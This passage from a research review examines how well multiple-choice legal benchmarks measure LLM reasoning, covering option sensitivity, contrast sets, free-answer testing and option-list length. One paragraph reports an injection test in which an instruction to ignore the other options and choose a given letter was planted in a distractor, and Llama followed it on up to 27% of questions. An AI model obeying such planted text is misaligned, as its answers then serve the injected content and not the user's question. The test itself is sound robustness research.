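The researchers take the model's two highest-scoring options and work out how much each part contributes to the lead of the first over the second. If the options contribute more than the question, they call the decision choice-sensitive. They also propose a new way to score the options, called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ):

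NPSQ(x) = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

NPSQ is 0 if the question makes no difference to an option, 1 if it makes the option certain, and negative if it makes the option less likely. The option with the highest NPSQ counts as the model's answer. Here is an example with invented probabilities for two of four options:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the question | 0.70 | 0.10 |
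| Probability with the question | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| NPSQ | −0.94 | +0.60 |

Ordinary scoring picks A, because 0.50 is more than 0.40. In natural logarithms, A leads by 0.22, which is +1.95 from the options plus −1.72 from the question, after rounding. The decision is therefore choice-sensitive. NPSQ picks B, because the question made B much more likely.

Cho and colleagues tested open Qwen, Llama and Mistral models on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. About 20–40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed all the options, as legal benchmarks usually do. The share was 50–60% when the model scored each option separately as a continuation of the question. Larger models were generally less choice-sensitive, but sometimes more so when the options were listed. They report no separate results for MMLU's law subjects.

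When Llama 3.1 8B answered MMLU questions with a letter, 23.6% of its decisions were choice-sensitive, and about 60% of those were correct, compared with 70% of the others. The options therefore contributed more than the question to around a fifth of its correct answers. In another test, the researchers replaced a distractor with an instruction to ignore the other options and choose a certain letter. Llama switched to the planted option on 27% of MMLU questions under ordinary scoring and on 10% under NPSQ.

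A model can use the question and still make a choice-sensitive decision. Suppose it gives the correct option a probability of 0.80 and the closest rival 0.10 without the question, and 0.95 and 0.04 with it. The question has almost tripled the ratio, from 8 to about 24, but the options still contribute more to the lead (2.08 against 1.09 in natural logs). A model that knows a legal code well could easily produce this pattern when the options are self-contained. The figure of 20–60% is therefore compatible with Balepur and Rudinger's result. To find out whether the model would have followed the question, an evaluator has to change the question so that a different option is correct.

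NPSQ also requires the probability of every option, which many commercial models don't reveal. A contrast set only requires the answers.

### Legal tests that change a decisive fact

No published study seems to have kept the options of a legal question and changed the stem so that a different option is correct. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) comes closest, with a test on CaseHOLD that kept the passage and all five holdings but replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe". This stops a model from matching the name to a holding, as it could in the sample item, where only the correct holding mentioned CommScope. For each of six open models, the program found a case name in 24 of 30 items, and the models changed their choice in 0–21.7% of those items. The models therefore seldom depended on the name, though they could still have matched other words in the passage.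 The correct holding also stayed the same, so the test can't show whether a model would change its answer if the law or the facts changed.

Other legal studies do change the correct answer, but they ask for a verdict or a list of statutes instead of offering several written options. The largest is by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, who built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. Each pair has one version whose facts establish a charge and another in which the charge fails because one decisive condition differs, such as the defendant acting in self-defence or being too young to be criminally responsible. A language model wrote the changed versions, two reviewers trained in criminal law checked each pair, and a law professor settled their disagreements. The reviewers disagreed on 12% of the candidates, which suggests that it is difficult to change one fact and be sure of the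 legal result. For example, if a defendant committed the same offence several times, a new fact that excuses one occasion leaves the charge standing.

Wang and colleagues also made a separate test from two other collections of cases, removing evidence until the charge was no longer established. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still found the charge established in 63% of these cases in one collection and 85% in the other. When there was enough evidence, it wrongly found the charge not established in less than 4% of cases.

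The researchers then trained the model on the pairs. On new pairs of the same kind, it judged about 99% of the individual cases correctly. But on the cases with too little evidence, its rate of wrong convictions rose to 96.5% and 94.3%. It had apparently learned to recognise how the pairs were made rather than to check whether the facts supported the charge. A model can therefore also pass a contrast test by using a shortcut, particularly if it was trained on similar pairs.

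Stronger models also have trouble with such changes. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) edited facts such as the amount of money involved or the defendant's intent, and asked models which criminal statutes applied. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer and 0.69 for naming the correct statutes. The first score counts any change, even from one wrong answer to another.

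Chen and colleagues also added material that should have made no difference, such as an inapplicable statute or an irrelevant expert opinion. GPT-5.2 listed the same statutes as before in only 6% of these cases. This material was written to mislead the model, so the result is not directly comparable with the one for decisive facts, but it shows why a changed answer means little without a control. *LexFlip* (2026), which tests whether automatic measures detect changes in legal meaning, recommends comparing each edit that changes the meaning with a paraphrase that preserves it.

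Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran at the University of Chicago had better results. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal and varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a car accident and varied its location, the parties' sympathy and whether the law was a fixed rule or a flexible standard. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 was right every time and did better than 61 US federal judges. Each experiment used only one basic case, so it's unclear how far the results extend to other areas of law.

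### Changing the rule or the date

An evaluator can also keep the facts and change the rule. Sadhu and colleagues did this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, asking first whether there was a violation of Article 8 (private and family life) and then of Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). Across six models, the verdict changed in 31–59% of cases. As a control, rewording the question without changing the article altered 14–23% of verdicts in the five models tested, so instability probably explains some of the changes between articles.

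The same verdict is often correct under both articles, and a model should then keep its answer. The researchers' results on confidentiality agreements are easier to interpret. The models had to say whether an agreement contained a certain obligation, then whether it contained a different one. The correct answers differed for 12 of the 30 agreements, so a model with perfect accuracy would have changed its answer in all 12. The six models, which were fairly small at 8 to 14 billion parameters, changed their answers in 50–67% of those 12 agreements.

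Changes in legislation offer a natural version of this test, because the same facts can lead to different results before and after an amendment. *LawShift*, a 2025 benchmark, uses such changes. The main finding of *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a Korean legal benchmark, is that models often failed to adjust their judgments when statutes changed. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that models relied on outdated law from their training data.

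Most legal benchmarks can't support this kind of test. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, surveys 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Only ten date every item, and nine record which version of a statute the answer relies on. None grades a model on whether it used the correct version.

### An example with four fixed options

Guha and colleagues' BusinessMart example can be turned into a small legal contrast set. Under *Hertz*, a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it. In every version, BusinessMart is incorporated in Delaware, the question is where it has its principal place of business, and the options are Texas, California, Florida and Delaware.

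| Version | Facts | Key |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | Most sales in Texas, officers run the company from California, factory in Florida | California |
| 2. Decisive change | Most sales in Texas, officers run the company from Florida, factory in California | Florida |
| 3. Irrelevant change | Most sales in Florida, officers run the company from California, factory in Texas | California |
| 4. Misleading label | Most sales in Texas, an office called "headquarters" in California used only for board meetings, officers run the company from Florida | Florida |

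Every stem mentions all four states, so a model can't find the answer by checking which option appears in the facts. A model that ignores the stem gets at most two of the four versions right.

If a model reliably gets both versions right across many items like these, its choices must depend on the facts that changed and not on the options alone. But it could still have matched the new wording to a different option without applying the rule. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, found this kind of behaviour outside law when they gave five older language models hypothetical situations that contradicted ordinary facts. The models consistently adjusted their predictions, but for most of them the adjustment came largely from simple word associations.

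Version 3 tests whether the model also changes its answer when it shouldn't, and version 4 catches a model that only looks for the word "headquarters". A model could still pass all four by picking whichever state appears next to "officers". To prevent this, an evaluator could describe what the officers do without using that word, for example by writing that the chief executive and finance director approve all budgets in Miami. The model would then have to recognise that these people are senior officers, that approving budgets is part of directing a company, and that Miami is in Florida. If a shortcut still worked across many such descriptions, it would be hard to distinguish from applying the rule.

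## Hiding the options and asking for a free answer

A model that correctly changes its answer when the facts of a question change is still choosing from a list that contains the correct answer. An evaluator can test whether the model could produce that answer itself by asking the same question without the options and comparing the two scores. No published study seems to have done this with legal questions and compared both accuracy and reasoning traces. The experimental evidence comes from mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge and stories about people's beliefs, so applying it to law takes some guesswork.

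### The closest legal evidence

Some legal studies report scores for both formats, but with different questions in each. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 questions that required a written answer. The best model scored 0.905 on the multiple-choice questions, while no model scored above 0.45 for the correctness of its written answers. The gap could come from the missing options, but it could also come from harder written questions or stricter grading.

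*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate questions in its benchmark on South Korean fire-safety rules, but two of its printed examples concern the same point of law. In one, a member of the public asks whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area of a storey. The fire-safety decree leaves the definition of floor area to a decree on buildings, which measures from the centrelines of the walls. To answer, a model has to follow that reference and apply the definition to the corridor. The multiple-choice example asks which definition of floor area to use and includes the centreline rule as an option, so a model only has to pick out the right definition and doesn't have to apply it to a corridor.

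Options can also point to the legal issue. Barros, Moore and Barros-King, in *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, discuss a US bar question about a defendant from State B whom a plaintiff sues in a federal court in State A. The accident happened in State C, and the defendant's only link with State A is a week's holiday there each year. Her first answer to the claim doesn't object to the court's jurisdiction over her. A week later she amends it to add the objection, then asks the court to dismiss the case. Should it? The options, slightly shortened, are:

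- A: No, because she waived the objection by leaving it out of her first answer
- B: No, because she received the court papers within 100 miles of the courthouse
- C: Yes, because she lacks minimum contacts with State A
- D: Yes, because nobody delivered the papers to her home

C is correct. The federal rules let a defendant add this objection by amending her answer within 21 days, and a yearly holiday is too weak a link when the accident happened elsewhere. The options name the late objection, the place of delivery and the contacts. Without the options, a model would have to identify on its own that all three might matter.

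Barros and colleagues suspect that reasons like these helped GPT-4 on the bar exam even more than cues in the question did, but they didn't test this by removing the options. Their indirect evidence comes from an essay question about a right of way. GPT-4 missed the relevant rule until the researchers named it. It then stated the rule fairly well but still reached the wrong conclusion. GPT-5 found the rule without help, so this kind of cue may matter less for newer models.

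### Showing the options before reasoning, after it or never

The largest experiment on removing options is by Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They tested 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks that included MMLU, science exams, mathematics, programming and economics. The main conditions differed in what the model saw and when:

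| What the model sees | When it can reason |
|---|---|
| Options only | After seeing the options |
| Question only | After seeing the question |
| Question and options together | After seeing both |
| Question first, options later | Before the options appear, then it must reply with one letter |
| Question first, options later | Before the options appear and again afterwards |

The researchers used the fourth condition for models that can answer without reasoning and the fifth for reasoning models. They also ran versions with a None option.

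Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, so the researchers removed questions that contained phrases such as "which of the following" or whose text stopped mid-sentence. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. For the comparison with free answers, they then kept only questions whose answers a program could check by testing whether two numbers were equal or two formulas simplified to the same expression.

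That last step excluded a kind of question that is typical of law. In the researchers' example, the question is whether a state court should look to federal or state law to decide the effect of a judgment, with options such as "State law, because X" and "State law, because Y". A program can check the words "state law" but not the reason, so the researchers scored such questions only when the model saw the options. The bar question about jurisdiction has the same form. Although MMLU includes law, the study's free-answer results provide very little evidence about legal questions of this kind.

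### Measuring the gain from the options

A model that answers a share A_FT of the questions correctly as free text, and only guesses among k options on the rest, would score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k with the options. Raman and colleagues call the amount by which the actual multiple-choice score, A_MC, exceeds this figure exploitation, or E. They write it as:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

If a model scores 80% with four options and 60% without them, E is (0.80 − 0.25) − (0.60 × 0.75) = 0.10. Guessing accounts for 10 points of the 20-point gain, and something else must explain the other 10.

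"Exploitation" is a loaded name for this, because a lawyer who had forgotten a rule but recognised it among the answer options would also have a positive E.

Because no multiple-choice score can exceed 100%, E also has a maximum of (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k. o3 scored 77.34% without options, so with four options its E could be at most 0.17, while a model that scored 40% could reach 0.45. This limit helps explain one of the study's more surprising results, that the reasoning models with the highest E were mostly small. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so the smaller ones had a high E largely because they did worse without options.

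### What the models gained

Large models, those with more than about 50 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Raman and colleagues write that the gap was even larger for reasoning models. That can't be true of o3, which had fewer than 23 points left to gain. But after a correction for lucky guesses, nearly every model still did better with the options, and reasoning models generally had a higher E than the others.

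Part of the gain could come from harmless corrections, such as when a model calculates 41 and chooses the nearest option, 42. But when a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, the researchers found that it had picked the option closest to its free answer only about 23% of the time, compared with 86% for Gemma 3 12B, a model without built-in reasoning. Reasoning models therefore seem to get most of their gain in other ways. The paper's summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, mentions working backwards from the options and eliminating unlikely ones. The summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that a model's wrong choice often gives a misleading picture of its mistake.

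*It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) also found a large loss when it paired medical multiple-choice questions with free-response versions. Performance on the free-response versions dropped by an average of 39.43% for three models, including GPT-4o.

However, the size of the loss depends heavily on which questions remain and how the evaluator grades them. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to help decide which questions still made sense without options, and kept only 48.9% of a sample of 1,000 from MMLU-Pro. On such questions, GPT-5-mini scored 87.3% with the options and 85.9% without them. Guessing among ten options on the questions it missed would be enough to raise 85.9% to 87.3%, so its E is practically zero. Guessing also explains almost all of GPT-4.1's drop from 81.0% to 78.7%.

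Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in both studies, lost 9.6 points in this test, far less than the 30 to 40 points that Raman and colleagues report for models of its size. The two studies used different mixes of questions, so the results don't contradict each other directly. But a search for fixed phrases can miss questions that depend on their options in some other way, and a strict grading program can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Both problems would lower the free-answer score and make the options look more helpful than they are.

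Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, adding options to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that normally has none. Each question got the correct answer and five plausible wrong ones. GPT-4.1 rose from 44% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 49% to 77%, whereas guessing on the questions they had missed would have brought them to only about 53% and 58%. Both models could apparently use the list to recognise or work out many answers they hadn't produced without it. The questions were written for free answers, so the gain can't come from stems that depended on their options.

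### When removing the options raised the score

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, by Gong, Li and colleagues, reports the opposite effect. They used HiToM, a test with short stories in which people move objects between containers and sometimes deceive each other. Some questions ask where an object really is, and others ask where one person thinks another person thinks it is. The answer is always the name of a container in the story, so free answers are easy to grade.

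Without the options, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 0.549 to 0.691. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also rose with reasoning turned on, from 0.481 to 0.629, but it fell with reasoning turned off.

The researchers also compared two traces by the same model on the same question. With the options visible, the model moved between them and looked for reasons that might support each one. Without them, it worked through the events of the story in order and arrived at an answer. Gong and colleagues conclude that the options had encouraged the model to match instead of deduce. The traces fit that explanation, but the paper shows only this one example. Something similar may happen on general knowledge and science questions. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* reports that traces written with the full question often used the same strategies as traces written from the options alone.

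Trace length alone could also explain much of the improvement, if removing the options made the traces shorter. Where the setting was adjustable, the researchers limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were concentrated at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of those traces may have reached the limit before giving an answer. In a separate test with the options still visible, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer. It scored 0.706, higher than its score without the options.

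The fall for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, from 0.557 with the options to 0.510 without them, is also weak evidence for the researchers' view that models without reasoning depend heavily on signals in the options. Random guessing could explain most of the fall. The HiToM question that Gong and colleagues print has 15 options. If the others do too, guessing on the questions the model got wrong without options would raise its score from 0.510 to about 0.543, only 0.014 below its score with them.

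### Reasoning before seeing the options

An evaluator can also combine the two formats by asking the model to reason about the question before showing it the options. The final answer is a letter, so nobody has to grade free text, and even questions with options like "State law, because X" can stay in the test.

Raman and colleagues let models without built-in reasoning output only a single letter once the options appeared. They couldn't restrict most reasoning models this way, because those models could think again after seeing the options and use them to find the answer. Qwen3 lets users switch reasoning off, so it could reason about the question first and then choose an option without further thought.

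The researchers compared this design with showing the options from the start. They wanted to count only the help that comes from having the question and options together, so they subtracted each model's options-only accuracy, A_O:

E_QMC = (A_MC − A_O) − (A_S − 1/k)

A_S is the share of questions that the model got right either as free text or when it chose a letter after reasoning. With four options and invented scores of 0.85 for A_MC, 0.35 for A_O and 0.65 for A_S, the result is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The correction is rather severe, because it subtracts the whole options-only advantage even though the model would have known some of those answers anyway. All but one of the models in this comparison still had a positive result, and the Qwen3 models had the largest. For the models with a positive result, seeing the options while reasoning therefore helped more than the options-only advantage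 can explain.

Raman and colleagues gave credit for either answer because models sometimes solved the question and then chose the wrong letter. Their figures for this range from 0.8% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Scoring only the final letter would miss these correct free answers, so the researchers recommend reporting reasoning and selection separately.

Gong and colleagues used the same order in a method called Think-to-Match. The model first reasons without the options, and a program stops the reasoning early if the word "wait" appears too often, since it usually marks another round of checking. The model then sees the options and matches its conclusion to one of them. This improved scores on HiToM, but the early stopping may account for part of the gain, since it had raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.481 to 0.557 even with the options visible throughout.

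The method didn't help on two other tests of beliefs and intentions, ToMATO and ToMBench, whose questions often have many reasonable answers. One question is why a girl called Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. Reasoning without the options, the model gave a plausible explanation, that the smile might signal agreement to go to the park. This matched none of the four options, which included that Xiao Hong wanted to suggest making new friends together and that she had seen something interesting. The explanation therefore didn't help the model choose between them.

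### Why options help in one test and hurt in another

Raman and colleagues' formula makes the different experiments easier to compare. None of these tests is a legal one:

| Test | Model | With options | Without options | Expected with guessing | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 6 options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.770 | 0.490 | 0.575 | +0.195 |
| SimpleQA, 6 options | GPT-4.1 | 0.680 | 0.440 | 0.533 | +0.147 |
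| MMLU-Pro, 10 options | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.710 | 0.614 | 0.653 | +0.057 |
| MMLU-Pro, 10 options | GPT-5-mini | 0.873 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.000 |
| HiToM, 15 options | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.557 | 0.510 | 0.543 | +0.014 |
| HiToM, 15 options | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.549 | 0.691 | 0.712 | −0.163 |
| HiToM, 15 options | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.654 | −0.173 |

Gong and colleagues attribute the difference from Raman's results to the type of reasoning. In mathematics, a model can check each option by substituting it into the equation, so a list of options narrows the search. Reasoning about people has fewer intermediate steps to check, and the model may settle on an option that only seems to fit.

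This doesn't explain HiToM very well, since its questions have definite answers that follow step by step from the story. A simpler explanation is that its list of options added almost no new information. The story already named the containers, so the options only gave the model up to 15 candidates to consider, which may have lengthened its reasoning. In SimpleQA, by contrast, the list contained a fact the model often couldn't recall. On this view, options help most when they supply something the model couldn't find itself, and can do harm when they mainly distract it.

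Legal questions differ in how much information their options add. The question about BusinessMart's principal place of business resembles HiToM, because the facts already name every state that could be the answer. Removing the options would take away little information, and a program could grade the reply. The Ukrainian question about what a child under 14 may do is more like SimpleQA, since a model might recognise the wording of the code without being able to recall it.

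The options in the bar question about jurisdiction supply possible legal issues, and a model can check each one against the rules and the facts, much as it can check a number in an equation. This suggests that the options would help, at least for models that don't find the issues themselves. But the question also has more than one reasonable free answer, like the one about Xiao Hong's smile. A model that reasoned first might correctly explain why the objection wasn't too late and say little about the contacts. Legal questions whose options contain rules or reasons probably resemble the cases in which options help, but this is a prediction from other subjects rather than a finding about law.

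In reference-style items, such as those that Fan and colleagues use in LEXam, deleting options like "i and iii" leaves the legal statements in the stem, so the model can still recognise correct law. The evaluator can ask the model to mark each statement true or false, as Liu and colleagues do with questions that depend on their options. Four statements allow 16 combinations, so the chance level falls from 25% with four options to about 6%. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only about 66% of the time. With the options visible, it might notice that its combination wasn't listed and look for its mistake. Its score could fall when the options are hidden, even if it reasons about every statement.

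### The difficulty of grading free answers

A free-answer score also depends on the grader. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned some exam questions into open ones and compared the verdicts of medical experts with those of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agreement on 743 answers was 0.649, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The experts accepted 220 answers and the model 270, so automatic grading would have raised the free-answer score by nearly seven percentage points.

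The errors can also go the other way. A senior physician who reviewed 74 of the disagreements found some answers that were less specific than the official one and others that addressed a valid reading of the question the examiner hadn't intended. Removing the options can create this second problem, because the options often show which reading the examiner meant. In the bar question, "yes, because the court has no jurisdiction over her" is correct but doesn't mention minimum contacts. A strict grader might reject it, and a lenient one might accept it from a model that never considered the contacts.

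Even specialists may disagree about how to grade legal answers. In a study of Thai bar exam essays, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), agreement among the human graders was only 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a panel of three language models. The models may make the same mistakes, so their higher agreement doesn't show that their grades are correct. Short answers should be easier to grade than essays, but if scores on a legal test drop by a few points when the options are removed, the grading could still account for the whole drop.

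## Adding more options and closer wrong answers

An evaluator can also leave the options visible and add more, or make the wrong ones harder to rule out. A model that had relied on easy eliminations should then score lower. Scores dropped by a large amount in all the legal experiments of this kind, and Fan and colleagues linked the drop in theirs to guessing and misleading cues. But a model that reasons about every question and sometimes makes mistakes would also lose points, and it is possible to estimate how many for the Swiss questions.

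### Swiss law questions with up to 32 options

Fan and colleagues tested models on 385 LEXam questions on Swiss law, each with five statements in the stem, using versions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. The stem and the order of the statements stayed the same. Each option is a combination of statements, such as "i and iii", and the distractors are chosen at random from the wrong combinations. Five statements can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways, counting "none of them", so the longest version lists every possible answer.

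Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the seven models at every length, but its score fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32. Some of that fall is lost luck, because guesses succeed less often on a longer list. Solving the earlier guessing formula for k, the share of questions a model knows, removes that luck from its accuracy A with n options:

k = (A − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

| Options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Corrected for chance | Expected if only guessing got harder |
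|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.6% | 58.1% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 51.6% | 44.6% | 63.4% |
| 16 | 45.2% | 41.6% | 60.8% |
| 32 | 35.6% | 33.5% | 59.5% |

Harder guessing therefore accounts for only about 9 of the 33 points that Gemini lost. The other six models also lost far more than harder guessing explains. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell the most, from 58.6% to 16.0%, or from 44.8% to 13.3% after correcting for guessing.

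### What a model of constant skill would score

The chance correction fits these questions poorly because it treats each answer as either known or a random guess, while a model can be right about four of the five statements. The following calculation, which is not in Fan and colleagues' paper, allows for partial knowledge.

Suppose a model judges each of the five statements correctly with probability p, independently of the others. With all 32 combinations listed, it picks the one that matches its judgements, and all five are correct with probability p⁵. Gemini's 35.6% accuracy implies a p of about 0.81. A shorter list often omits the matching combination. Suppose the model then picks the listed option that differs from its judgements on the fewest statements, breaking ties at random.

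For example, the correct answer might be "i and iii", while the model wrongly classifies iv as true as well. With 32 options, it picks "i, iii and iv" and gets the question wrong. With four options, "i, iii and iv" has only about a one in ten chance of being listed. If it isn't listed, the correct answer differs from it by just one statement, and usually no other option is as close.

| Statements misjudged | Share of questions | Right with 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
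|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 40.8% | 73% | 48% | 20% | 0% |
| Two | 18.7% | 29% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Three or more | 4.8% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Predicted score** | | 71% | 56% | 44% | 36% |
| **Gemini's actual score** | | 69% | 52% | 45% | 36% |

The prediction matches the actual score at 32 options because that score was used to find p. The other three predictions are within five points of the actual scores, each of which has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A model's score could therefore drop about as much as Gemini's did even if its legal skill stayed the same. A model that makes a single mistake on a question will usually still answer correctly with four options, but will always answer incorrectly with 32.

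This does involve elimination, but Fan and colleagues prompted the models to do it by asking them to explain briefly why each incorrect option was wrong or less convincing.

The assumption of independent errors is probably too generous. Some questions will be easy throughout and others hard throughout, so a model's mistakes tend to cluster. The opposite extreme is the one behind the chance correction, where a model knows all five statements or nothing. Both extremes can be used to predict a model's four-option score from its 32-option score:

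| Model | 32 options, actual | 4 options, if all or nothing | 4 options, if independent | 4 options, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 50.2% | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 48.1% | 69.3% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3% | 42.9% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.9% | 41.9% | 62.1% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 39.5% | 58.8% | 53.7% |
| o3-mini | 17.0% | 35.7% | 53.1% | 50.0% |
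| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.0% | 35.0% | 51.8% | 58.6% |

Six of the seven models fall between the two predictions, so partial knowledge and elimination are enough to explain their scores. The exception is DeepSeek-V3, which scored about seven points higher with four options than even the higher prediction, which assumes independent errors. It may have relied more on the short list in some other way, or had trouble with the long one. Explaining why 31 options are wrong takes a lot of text, and the researchers limited models of its type to 4,096 tokens per answer. They also numbered the options instead of lettering them when there were more than 26.

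However, the calculation doesn't show that the other models were reasoning. It assumes only that a model judges 81% of statements correctly, for whatever reason. A model could do this by semantic matching, judging each statement by whether it sounds like Swiss law without applying that law to the facts. Matching of this kind would produce the same curve, and the options-only test can't detect it in LEXam.

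A small human comparison shows why the fall in scores shouldn't be read as a lack of understanding. Fan and colleagues gave 30 four-option questions on Swiss law to a bachelor's student, who scored 60%, and a doctoral-level jurist, who scored 80%. If those questions had five statements each, the same calculation predicts a score of only about 50% for the jurist with 32 options.

It also partly explains why the gap between Gemini's English and German scores grew from about 10 points with four options (75.2% and 64.9%) to 22 with 32 options (49.6% and 27.6%). If Gemini judged about 87% of the English statements correctly and 77% of the German ones, the gap would grow from about 16 points to 22 without any change in skill. Fan and colleagues instead take the widening gap as a sign of weaker German under more complex conditions. The gap may not be caused by language, either. The English questions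 seem to be the ones from an introductory course on Swiss law, which is probably easier than tax law or criminal procedure. The English, introductory and interdisciplinary groups each contain 137 of the 385 questions, and Gemini's scores on the English and interdisciplinary groups are identical.

### Longer lists in other subjects

Outside law, adding answer options doesn't always lower the score. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared questions with 5 and 11 options. On school maths problems, GPT-4o and the Llama models showed no statistically significant difference in scores, as one would expect if a model can calculate the answer and then find it in the list. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, all the models' scores differed significantly between the two.

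*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) combined the options of several questions into a shared pool, which lowered every model's accuracy on every general benchmark tested. In a close parallel to LEXam's five statements, when the groups grew from three questions to six on a reading test, Qwen3-32B's accuracy per question fell only from 0.70 to 0.64, but the share of groups it answered entirely correctly fell from 0.35 to 0.09. Most of the second drop comes from requiring six correct answers instead of three, since 0.70³ is 0.34 and 0.64⁶ is 0.07.

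In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) ran the most careful test of list length. They studied Laya, a small neural network that reads a text and a list of options and scores all the options at once, without writing any reasoning. Its task was to sort messages, such as support tickets, into categories. Each longer list contained all the options of the shorter ones, so the only change to an item was the added distractors. They point out that MMLU-Pro, by contrast, went from four options to ten and made the questions harder at the same time, so its lower scores can't be attributed to either change alone.

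Khan and colleagues found that Laya's accuracy followed a simple rule over most of their tests:

log(A / (1 − A)) = a − c × log(n − 1)

The constant a reflects how easy the questions are, and c measures how fast accuracy falls as distractors are added. If c is 1, doubling the number of distractors halves the odds of a correct answer. For Laya, c was between 0.68 and 0.88. The rule was fitted on lists of up to six options and predicted accuracy with 7 to 12 options to within 0.6 percentage points on average. However, it failed on a set of 35 labels drawn from five classification schemes.

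Applying the same formula to Gemini's LEXam scores gives a c of roughly 0.57, and the constant-skill calculation gives about 0.65. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison. But a network that only scores options and a hypothetical reasoner with fixed skill both produce a smooth decline, so the decline is weak evidence for either explanation.

### Newer models

The seven models in the LEXam experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and no published study seems to have repeated it with newer ones. Fan and colleagues tested some 2026 models on a larger set of 16-option questions, where GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%. Both scores are well above the 6% expected by chance, but they don't show how either model's accuracy would change with more or fewer options.

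*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 125 LEXam questions at each of the four answer-list lengths. The models tested included GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All eight models in the main comparison scored lower with 32 options than with four, but each length had different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

The same study shows why evaluators should look at accuracy over many items, not individual answer changes. When the researchers reversed the order of the options on 1,700 questions, 500 of them legal, GPT-6.1-sol changed its choice on 170. Its number of correct answers rose by only six, because gains and losses almost cancelled out. Adding an option also moves the others around, so a model that changes its answer may be reacting to the new order rather than the new option.

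### Closer wrong answers in Saudi commercial law

Khan and colleagues also found that the strongest single distractor predicted Laya's errors better than the number of distractors that could beat the correct answer head-to-head. This suggests that the choice of distractors may matter more than their number. Two legal benchmarks have tested the effect of this choice while keeping the number of options at four.

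Abu Shairah and colleagues built two versions of ALARB's task of picking the article that a Saudi court cited, with 1,159 questions each. In the first, the three wrong articles are random ones from the same statute as the correct article. In the second, they are the three articles closest in meaning to the correct one, from any of the statutes. The researchers measured closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

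| Model | Random articles, same statute | Most similar articles | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 76.8% | 13.6 |
| o4-mini | 90.1% | 73.6% | 16.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.7% | 77.3% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.6% | 67.9% | 16.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.6% | 67.5% | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2% | 71.3% | 10.9 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | 81.8% | 52.7% | 29.1 |

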